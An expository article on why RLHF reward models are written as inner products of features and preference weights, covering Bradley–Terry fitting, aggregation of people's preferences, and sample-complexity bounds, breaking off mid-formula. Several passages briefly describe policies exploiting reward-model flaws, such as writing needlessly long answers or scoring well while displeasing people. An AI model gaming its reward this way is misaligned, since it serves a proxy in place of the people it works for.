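# The linear reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why utility is written as an inner product, and what that form can and cannot represent

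## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the linear form

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives every action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In RLHF, developers instead fit a function called a reward model to human judgements and use its output as the reward. Most RLHF theory also assumes that a person's utility for an answer, meaning how good that person thinks it is, is the inner product of a vector describing the answer and a vector describing what the person cares about.

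*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 because reward functions are hard to write. Nobody has a good formula for how a household robot should behave, for example, and training on a poor formula tends to produce behaviour that exploits its gaps, such as leaving a game early to avoid a negative score. Comparing behaviours is easier for people, who need only pick the better of two and need not be able to produce a good one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as its main early reference. They trained agents on Atari games from human choices between stretches of play. Work on language models followed from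 2019, and OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Developers therefore first fine-tune it on example answers, which produces the starting model for RLHF.

1. The starting model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, so that the preferred answers get the higher scores.
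3. The language model generates answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this role the language model goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers.

The team and datasets can be modest in size. InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that made this recipe standard, used about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, though these are far from independent.

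A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and enough training against it yields answers that score well and that people do not like. Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. For each prompt the training objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the expectation runs over answers y that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A reward gap of g between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by exp(g/β), which for a small β turns a slight difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

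RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to Lambert, RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where no such check exists and the reward has to come from people.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires some rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of RLHF uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In its original form every item i has a strength p_i > 0, and a judge picks i over j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), turns this into

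P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. Under this model, people may choose the answer they value less, and they do so more often when the two scores are close.

Given n recorded choices, with y⁺ for the answer that the person chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected, the log-likelihood of a reward model is

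ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the reward model that maximizes this sum, and hence the probability of the observed choices. A comparison lowers the sum by about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response three points above the rejected one, and by about 3.05 if it scores the chosen response three points below, so confident errors influence the fit most.

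The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward does not change the fit (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The InstructGPT team set the undetermined constant by shifting the scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

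### Features, weights and the linear reward

Nothing so far restricts the shape of r. The linear form does so in two moves. A feature map φ assigns to each answer y, given its prompt x, a list of d numbers φ(x, y), the option embedding. A preference vector θ, also of length d, states how much each number counts. The linear reward is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y).

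Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(θ·[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]).

The term in brackets is the feature difference, and a comparison depends on the two answers only through this difference. Estimating θ is therefore an ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

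The reward is linear in the features φ, but it may be a very complicated function of the words in the answer, because φ may be one. What the reward model can represent therefore depends on φ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, an early and influential theoretical treatment, assume a "known and fixed feature function" and explain that in a language model it usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained network. That layer converts an internal vector, the hidden state, into predictions about the next word. Without it, the network turns a prompt and an answer into a vector. Liu and colleagues list the length of that vector for several models: 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

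Real reward models look much like this. According to Lambert, the default design puts a small linear layer on top of the hidden state at the end of the answer, and that layer outputs the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers this architecture as a partial justification for assuming that the true reward is linear. It is only partial for two reasons. First, developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features φ change along with the weights θ. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and fix φ to keep the analysis simple. Second, the linear layer is part of the fitted model, and engineers' choice to use it is no evidence that anyone's actual preferences are linear in the same features.

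*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) defines the class of linear functions over a fixed φ and separately assumes that the true reward belongs to that class. This means that some vector θ* of bounded length reproduces the true reward exactly. Statisticians call this kind of assumption realizability.

Some researchers do keep φ frozen. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted only directions in the 4,096-dimensional hidden space of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. On Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons that records who made each choice, the model's original reward layer predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and one new shared direction did about three percentage points better.

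Some linear rewards use features that a person can read, unlike the unnamed features of a hidden state. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model to rate answers on five attributes, then scored each answer as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, leaving out complexity and verbosity. This is θ·φ with three features. The team chose the weights that best separated good from bad answers on a benchmark, rather than asking people how they trade correctness against coherence. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the features are yes-or-no criteria specific to each prompt. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and one version of the reward is a weighted sum of the results. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging criterion scores as the default in rubric-based training.

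### Whose preference vector?

The same formula serves three different purposes in the literature, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Zhu and colleagues write the true reward as that of "a human", with a single vector θ*, and treat every comparison in the data as a noisy observation of that reward. Under this model, when two people disagree about a comparison, at least one of them has chosen against the shared reward by chance. The standard pipeline makes the same assumption when it fits one reward model to the choices of all the labelers.

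Some models give each person i a separate vector θᵢ but use the same feature map for everyone, so they can represent real disagreement. *LoRe* (2025) does this with a small set of shared basis rewards and separate weights for each user. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the population as a probability distribution over θ. It explicitly assumes that text embeddings are rich enough for people's preferences to be linear in them. It is less clear whether separate vectors help in practice. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from them on two large data sets.

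*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) also gives each participant a vector of their own, but its procedure outputs a single vector θ for the whole group. Like the result of an election, θ need not match any participant's own vector, so it makes more sense to ask whether it is a fair or sensible compromise than whether it is accurate, as one would ask of an estimate of a shared θ*.

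Choice data alone cannot show which of these accounts is right. Contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that all their comparisons were equally close. We would see this rate if everyone shared one reward and each person picked the better answer about 84% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes and, on each question, 84% of people sincerely wanted one answer and 16% wanted the other.

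### Two people and two answers

A small example shows how the three uses differ. Let the features be accuracy and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer A is careful and long, with φ(A) = (0.9, 0.2). Answer B is rougher and short, with φ(B) = (0.6, 0.8). The feature difference φ(A) − φ(B) is (0.3, −0.6), so choosing A over B gains 0.3 in accuracy and loses 0.6 in brevity.

| Preference vector θ | Reward of A | Reward of B | A − B | Probability of choosing A |
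|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), first person | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| (1, 1), second person | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.426 |
| (2, 1), their average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The person who weighs accuracy three times as heavily as brevity prefers A by 0.3. The person who weighs the two equally prefers B by the same margin. If both answer the question many times and the developer pools the results, A wins half of the comparisons, and the best single θ for this pair is any vector that gives A and B equal reward. The average, (2, 1), is one such vector. It does not describe a typical person, since neither of the two is indifferent between A and B, but it has some merit as a summary because the reward it assigns to any answer is exactly the mean of the two people's utilities. It also ranks a third answer, C = (0.8, 0.7), above A and B, as both people do.

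Training enlarges these differences. If the starting model produces only A and B, equally often, and β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by exp(3), or about 20. A policy trained on the first person's reward therefore gives A about 95% of the time, and one trained on the second person's reward gives B about 95% of the time. A policy trained on the average of the two rewards still gives each answer half the time.

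The example also assumes that people trade accuracy against brevity at a constant rate. Under θ = (3, 1), a gain of 0.1 in accuracy is worth a loss of 0.3 in brevity, whether the answer is nearly perfect or mostly wrong and whether the prompt is about a drug dose or a film. A real person might well not trade this way. Different features could accommodate that person, and at the extreme, features can be chosen so that the formula can represent any utilities. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) note in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that giving each option its own coordinate recovers a classical model of voting in which a voter's utilities need only be non-negative and sum to one. With φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1), the vector θ is simply the list of the person's utilities for A and B, and the inner product picks one of them out. Such features don't help to score an answer that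 nobody has yet compared. RLHF has to score such answers, so it uses a few thousand features that were fixed before anyone expressed a preference. With those features, the formula makes a substantive assumption about people's preferences, which can be false.

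## Why the inner product is used

The linear reward is an assumption that can be false. Most arguments for it show that it is convenient, and few bear on whether people's preferences are linear in a given set of features.

### The form before language models

In the 1960s the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want goods for their characteristics, such as a meal's nutrients and taste. His theory therefore includes a feature map, but it doesn't require utility to be a weighted sum of the features, since utility can be almost any function of them.

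The weighted sum became standard in the study of choices between distinct options, such as ways of travelling to work. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys models in which a person's utility for an option is α·z + ε. Here z is a list of "numerical functions" of the measured data, α holds their weights, and ε is random. If everyone has the same α, and the ε's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, choices between two options follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

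McFadden also lets α vary from person to person. In his example, a shop that sells a bicycle and a pony adds a second bicycle that differs from the first only in colour. The new bicycle should take customers from the first bicycle and hardly any from the pony. Varying tastes allow for this, while a single shared α makes the pony lose customers too. But the model with varying tastes was impractical to compute for more than four options, and in 1976 McFadden counted "computational advantages" among the attractions of the model with a shared α.

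Researchers used the same form in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) and Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a simulated car, these included its lane and its distance from the car ahead. The form also appears in work on dueling bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Zhu and colleagues began their analysis of RLHF with a bound on the error in θ taken from that literature.

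### The last layer is already linear

In its last step, a language model takes the inner product of its hidden state with one vector for each word in the vocabulary, then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Pretraining therefore favours hidden states from which an inner product can extract useful information. A reward model's linear head reuses those hidden states and adds only a few thousand weights to a network with billions.

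This is a good reason to expect a linear head to work reasonably well, but it isn't evidence about people's preferences, because any network that ends in a weighted sum is linear in the output of the layer before it.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out that the reused hidden states also encode signals unrelated to preference, and that the reward head can learn to rely on them. If longer answers won more often in the data, for example, a direction that tracks length would get a positive weight, and a policy trained on that reward would learn to write needlessly long answers.

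### Fitting the weights is a convex problem

With φ fixed, fitting θ is a logistic regression, and its loss has no false minima. To see why, let z be the feature difference for one comparison, chosen answer minus rejected answer. The loss on that comparison is

ℓ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−θ·z)).

Its gradient is −(1 − σ(θ·z)) z, so each step of gradient descent moves θ towards z, and moves it further the less the model expected the choice. The matrix of second derivatives is

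σ(θ·z)(1 − σ(θ·z)) z zᵀ.

Along any direction v, the curvature is therefore σ(θ·z)(1 − σ(θ·z))(v·z)², which is never negative. The total loss is a sum of terms with this curvature, so it is convex, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

The curvature also shows how well the data determine the weights in each direction. A comparison adds curvature only along its own feature difference, so a direction at right angles to every feature difference in the data stays flat. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses this to choose questions. Its algorithm keeps a running sum of the curvature matrices from past comparisons and next asks about the prompt and pair of answers for which that sum leaves the most uncertainty.

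The loss may not have a minimum. If some θ ranks every comparison in the data correctly, the loss falls every time the length of θ is doubled. Theorists avoid this by limiting the length of θ, as Das and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do.

The loss is no longer convex when the features are trained too. For example, if the network multiplies a single feature difference of 1 by a trainable number w, and the head multiplies the result by θ, the reward gap is θw. The settings (θ, w) = (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a gap of 4 and a loss of about 0.02, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives a gap of 0 and a loss of about 0.69. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints, so this loss isn't convex in θ and w together.

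Convexity is a minor benefit for engineers, who routinely train non-convex networks. It matters more in proofs, where theorists use it to turn a bound on the noise in the data into a bound on the error in θ. Neither use depends on whether the linear model is true, because logistic regression can be fitted just as easily when the model is wrong.

### Adding up people's utilities

Suppose person i has utility θᵢ·φ(x, y) and a developer gives that person weight wᵢ. Then

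Σ wᵢ (θᵢ·φ(x, y)) = (Σ wᵢθᵢ)·φ(x, y).

A weighted sum of linear utilities is also a linear utility, and its preference vector is the weighted sum of the individual vectors. Total utility can therefore be described with d numbers, however many people there are. Many other families of utility functions don't have this property. For example, if each person has an ideal answer length and loses utility in proportion to the distance from it, the total has a kink at every person's ideal, so a single ideal length can't describe it.

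This is useful only if a weighted sum is the right thing to want. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give the usual justification, a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and a policy is one of these. It makes three assumptions:

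- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Social utility must then equal a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. By the third assumption, social utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each person an expected utility halfway between those of the two lotteries, and by the second assumption the same is true for society. A function of the list that preserves all such mixtures is a weighted sum plus a constant. Ruling out negative weights requires a further assumption, that society prefers whatever everyone prefers.

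The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. The forum essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights. He argued that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, and would then maximize average utility.

Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption on grounds of fairness. Suppose two patients need one kidney equally badly and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. The assumption implies that society is also indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to the first patient, though many people think the coin toss is fairer. Amartya Sen criticized the interpretation of the theorem, arguing that its utilities only represent how people rank gambles, so a weighted sum of them need not be a sum of well-being.

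In RLHF, different people's θ vectors may also not be on a common scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the length of a person's θ reflects how consistently they choose. Someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly gets a short θ and has little influence on an unweighted average. Ge and colleagues prevent this by giving every person's vector length one, but this assumes that nobody's preferences are stronger overall than anyone else's.

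Harsanyi's theorem applies to any utilities, linear or not, so it does not support the assumption that they are linear. The standard pipeline also does not compute the weighted sum, because fitting one reward to pooled choices does not in general produce the average θ.

### Policies with the same average features

Averages also simplify when they run over a policy's answers. The expected reward of a policy π is

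E[θ·φ(x, y)] = θ·E[φ(x, y)],

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the answers that π generates. Two policies with the same average features therefore get the same expected reward, whatever θ is.

In the earlier example, answers A and B have accuracy and brevity of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8). A policy that gives each of them half the time has average features (0.75, 0.5). A policy that always gives a third answer, D, with features (0.75, 0.5), has the same average, so both policies score 2.75 for the first person and 1.25 for the second. RLHF training might still favour one of the two policies, because the KL penalty depends on how far each has moved from the starting model.

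Abbeel and Ng based an imitation learning method on this property. If a learner's average features are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected reward is within ε of the expert's for every θ of length at most one, so the learner doesn't need to know the expert's θ. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses the same property to bound the error in a policy's estimated reward. That error is the inner product of the error in θ with the policy's average features, and it can be much smaller than the error on the worst single answer.

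Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the idea to a model that chooses between pairs of options. For each pair, they subtract one half from the model's probability of choosing the first option and multiply the feature difference by the result. They then average over the pairs the model will face to get a vector they call the model's impact. Each person's gain over random choice is the inner product of θᵢ with the impact. With finitely many pairs, the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, so finding the model that maximizes the total gain is a linear optimization problem. A planner can add limits on the harm to any one group.

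The property also makes it easier to see what linearity excludes. Suppose a reader can use an answer only if its accuracy is at least 0.7. Answer D always meets that standard, while the even mixture of A and B meets it half the time. This reader strongly prefers the policy that always gives D, but no θ on these two features can express that preference.

### Enriching the features

The best reply to such examples is to change the features. A third feature that equals 1 when accuracy is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise represents the reader exactly. Adding accuracy × brevity as a feature would represent someone who cares about brevity only in accurate answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues make this defence and note that their results apply unchanged to the enriched features. The convexity argument and both averaging arguments also apply unchanged.

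The defence applies even to features that make it impossible to learn the utility of an answer missing from the data. One-hot features, which give each answer its own coordinate as in the two-answer example earlier, make any utility function linear, with θⱼ as the person's utility for answer j. But if answer 7 never appears in a comparison, its coordinate is zero in every feature difference, so θ₇ has no effect on the likelihood and the data are compatible with any score for that answer. Nearly all answers are missing from any dataset, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 words.

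A milder version of the problem affects ordinary features. If the feature differences in n comparisons are linearly independent, then for any n reward gaps, some θ produces them. With 4,096 features, a linear reward will typically fit a few thousand comparisons perfectly, even if the choices were made by coin toss. The linear form starts to rule out some combinations of reward gaps only when there are more comparisons than features. Adding every square and pairwise product of the 4,096 features raises their number to about 8.4 million, so it then takes far more comparisons to reach that point.

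The substantive claim is therefore that utility is linear in a φ that is fixed before the comparisons are collected and whose dimension is small compared with the number of comparisons.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, identify another limit on enriching φ when many people's choices are pooled. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The part due to answers that φ cannot distinguish shrinks as φ gets richer, while the part due to disagreements that no single score can represent tends to grow. In their example, two thirds of people's choices favour y₁ over y₂, two thirds favour y₂ over y₃, and two thirds favour y₃ over y₁, which is a Condorcet cycle. To match these proportions, each answer would have to score log 2 ≈ 0.69 above the next one in the cycle, which is impossible because the three gaps must sum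 to zero. Features that cannot separate y₁ from y₃ hide the cycle, which appears once the features separate all three answers.

Richer features can't make the best possible reward worse if the new φ keeps all the old information and the score head is unrestricted, because every reward that the old φ allowed is still available. In the example, the best reward under either set of features gives all three answers the same score, so enriching the features makes no difference. However, Dong and colleagues found, in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, that the total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Limited data or imperfect fitting would explain that better than the cycles alone.

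### The linear representation hypothesis

To explain why a few thousand features might be enough, Ge and colleagues appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their hidden space. If the hypothesis holds for politeness, for example, the inner product of the hidden state with a "politeness" direction measures how polite an answer is.

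There is decent evidence that models represent many features as directions. The best-known early example comes from word vectors in 2013, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Researchers have since trained linear classifiers to read properties such as sentiment from the hidden states of language models, and have changed a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden state. There are exceptions. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than a single "day" direction.

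Even if accuracy and brevity each have a direction of their own, a person's utility may not be linear in the hidden state. It could be the product of the two, or depend on a threshold, as the reader's did above. The argument works only if "how good this person would find this answer" is itself a concept that the network represents as a direction. That may be roughly true for common tastes, which people express often in the training data, but it seems less likely for unusual ones. Ge and colleagues state the assumption clearly but do not test it.

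Eldagla and colleagues came closer to testing whether utility is linear by fitting a single direction to frozen hidden states. This direction predicted about two thirds of held-out choices, so a linear readout captures some real information about preferences. The errors on the other third could come from careless clicking, disagreement between people or nonlinear utility, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish between these causes.

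### What the theorems cover

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) notes that work on statistical guarantees for RLHF uses the linear assumption extensively. Those guarantees assume φ is known, but developers usually train it together with θ. The features then depend on the same data as the weights, so the guarantees do not directly apply.

Freezing φ would fix only half of the problem, because the true utility may still not be linear in φ. Latham and Moharrami write that "a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability". Logistic regression will find weights even for the reader with the accuracy threshold, and they may predict many of that reader's choices, though no weights reproduce the utility. Latham and Moharrami add that their confidence bound does not automatically extend to rewards whose features are trained jointly with the weights. If the true utility lies outside the span of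 φ, an error bound has to include its distance from that span, and more comparisons do not necessarily reduce that distance.

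## How many comparisons are needed, and when the trained policy is good

Even if people's choices follow a linear reward exactly, a developer may have too few comparisons to estimate θ* well, and a good estimate can still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues analysed both problems in 2023, and much of the later theory tightens their bounds or changes their setting.

### The error in the fitted weights

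Zhu and colleagues start from n comparisons that someone has already collected. They assume the following:

- φ is known, and every φ(x, y) has length at most L.
- The true reward is θ*·φ(x, y), where θ* has length at most B and its coordinates sum to zero.
- Each choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, independently of the others.

The sum-to-zero condition suits one-hot features, where adding the same number to every coordinate of θ does not change the choice probabilities. The estimate θ̂ maximizes the likelihood among vectors that meet the same two conditions as θ*.

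Let zᵢ be the feature difference in comparison i, and let M be the average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ over the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a fixed constant and γ depends on how large reward gaps can be.

In the theorem's left-hand side, the matrix M acts as an average over comparisons, since vᵀMv is the average of (v·zᵢ)². If v is the error θ̂ − θ*, then v·zᵢ is the error in the estimated reward gap between the two answers in comparison i. The theorem therefore bounds the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps over the dataset. Halving this error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes twice as many for the same error.

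If v is orthogonal to every zᵢ, then vᵀMv is zero however long v is. So the bound can hold even when the estimate is badly wrong in a direction that no comparison covers.

The proof has three steps. First, θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ*, because it maximizes the likelihood. Second, each comparison adds curvature of at least γ(v·zᵢ)² to the loss along v, so θ̂ can be far from θ* only if the loss has a steep slope at θ*. Third, that slope is probably small, because each comparison contributes zᵢ times the difference between the actual choice and its probability, and these differences average to zero. The slope therefore shrinks like √(d/n), and dividing by γ gives the bound. The third step requires realizability, meaning that some θ* gives the correct probabilities.

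The bound is more useful for seeing how the error scales than for deciding how many comparisons to buy. With 4,096 features and 33,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.35. Since 1/γ is at least 4, the right-hand side is at least 1.4 times C, and the paper doesn't give a value for C. A reward gap of 1.4 raises the probability of choosing the better answer from 50% to 80%, so a bound of this size is of little practical use.

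This theorem relies on the reward being linear in its parameters θ. Zhu and colleagues also prove a version for rewards that are nonlinear in θ, such as those of a neural network, but it contains an extra term that grows with the reward's second derivative in θ and doesn't shrink as n increases. They leave open how to remove this term.

### The cost of large reward gaps

If two answers differ in reward by g, the curvature that their comparison adds is proportional to

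σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) = 1/(2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)).

This is 1/4 for equal answers and falls roughly like exp(−g) as the gap grows. The constant γ is the smallest value it can take. Zhu and colleagues state it as

γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)),

which makes 1/γ about 5 when LB = 1 and about 150 when LB = 5. This understates the problem. Two feature vectors of length L can differ by a vector of length 2L, so the reward gap can reach 2LB, and the proof in the paper's appendix does use 2LB. With that correction, 1/γ is about 9.5 when LB = 1 and about 22,000 when LB = 5. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/γ², which is about 91 in the first case and 485 million in the second.

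This is because the size of a gap is hard to estimate when people almost always choose the same answer. With a gap of 10, people choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. A developer with a few thousand comparisons would probably see no such choice, whether the gap was 10 or 12. The problem is worse for long tasks, because if people compare whole sequences of H steps, the total gap can reach 2HLB, and 1/γ grows like exp(2HLB).

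The bound is pessimistic because it treats every comparison as if it had the largest possible gap. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the counterpart of 1/γ while training a linear reward on features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and got about 172, with a standard deviation of 85. A value of 172 corresponds to a largest gap of about 5.1. This value is far below 22,000, but squaring it still multiplies the number of comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' bound by almost 30,000.

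In online RLHF, the developer can avoid such gaps by collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, gave the first algorithm for which the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially with R_max, the largest possible difference in reward between two answers. Earlier bounds for online RLHF grew exponentially with R_max.

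Some earlier methods compare each answer from the current policy with one from the starting model. As the policy improves, its answers nearly always win, so the comparisons no longer show which of its answers are best. Suppose the starting model's answer has reward 0. A new answer with reward 5 beats it 99.3% of the time, and one with reward 10 beats it 99.995% of the time. These rates are hard to tell apart. Against an opponent with reward 5, the same two answers win 50% and 99.3% of the time, and a handful of comparisons is enough to notice the difference.

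The algorithm therefore replaces the opponent in stages. In each stage, a fixed opponent supplies the second answer in every comparison, and the algorithm trains a new policy to beat it, with a bonus for trying answers that might have a high win rate. The new policy becomes the next stage's opponent. Training against even a weak opponent produces a policy that beats it by a constant amount of reward, so after about R_max stages the opponent is close to the best policy. From then on, the relevant reward gaps are small, and the policy's shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate.

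Finding a policy within ε of the best then takes on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, which is more than exp(10), about 22,000, but less than the 485 million that 1/γ² contributes to Zhu and colleagues' bound. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of a choice is itself linear in features of the two answers, but under a linear reward the probability is σ(θ·z), which is not linear in z. Chen and colleagues extend the result beyond this assumption with a more general measure of complexity.

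Their experiments give clearer evidence for the explanation of the problem than for the size of the benefit. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model, a simplified version of the algorithm won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, while a standard online method won 72.4%. In a separate test, they trained one policy on pairs of its own answers and another on pairs that each included an answer from the starting model. Between the second and third rounds, the first policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 87% to 91%, and the second's rose from 87% to 89%.

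### A good estimate and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues judge a policy by its shortfall, meaning how much less true reward it earns on average than the best policy. They first consider the greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward. Their appendix uses an example with one prompt and four answers to prove that this policy can do badly even when the bound on θ̂ is small.

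The true preference vector is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the limit on its length is B = 2. The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between answers 1 and 2 and one comparison between answers 2 and 3.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if answer 2 beats answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

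Answers 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them determines θ₂ accurately, but the only evidence about θ₁ comes from the comparison between answers 2 and 3. Answer 3 is better by 1, but answer 2 still wins with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising as θ₁ increases, so the estimate of θ₁ is bounded only by the limit on the length of θ, which stops it at about 1.36 when n is large. The fitted reward then ranks answer 1 highest, so the greedy policy gives answer 1, whose true reward is 1.0 lower than that of answer 4.

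For large n, the average shortfall is therefore about 0.27, and more comparisons of answers 1 and 2 never reduce it. Zhu and colleagues use a looser calculation and state that the shortfall is at least 0.1.

This is consistent with the bound on θ̂. The error in θ₁ is about 2.36, but only one of the n feature differences involves θ₁, so the error contributes 2.36/√n to the root-mean-square error. The average error over the dataset becomes small as n grows, but the policy's decision depends on θ₁, the one weight that the data barely constrain.

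The dataset in this example grows without ever repeating its one useful comparison. If a fixed fraction of the comparisons were between answers 2 and 3, the greedy policy would eventually find answer 4. Real datasets can still resemble the example, with many comparisons overall but very few about, say, drug doses. A policy that searches for the highest fitted reward is also likely to find answers whose fitted reward is too high.

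### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy by the worst preference vector that is still plausible. The bound on θ̂ gives a set of plausible vectors around the estimate, which contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. If M is invertible and f is the right-hand side of that bound, the pessimistic value of a policy π is

θ̂·u(π) − f · √(u(π)ᵀ M⁻¹ u(π)), with u(π) = E[φ(x, π(x))] − v.

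Here v is a reference vector the developer chooses. The first term is the policy's estimated advantage over v. The second is a penalty that is large when that advantage depends on directions the data rarely cover. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

In the four-answer example, if v is the features of answer 3, answers 1 and 2 get a penalty that doesn't shrink as n grows, because their advantage over answer 3 depends on θ₁. Answer 4's advantage depends only on θ₂, so its penalty shrinks like 1/√n. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses answer 3 while n is small, with a loss of 0.1, and switches to answer 4 once n is large enough, which brings the loss to zero.

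With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · √(u(π*)ᵀ M⁻¹ u(π*)),

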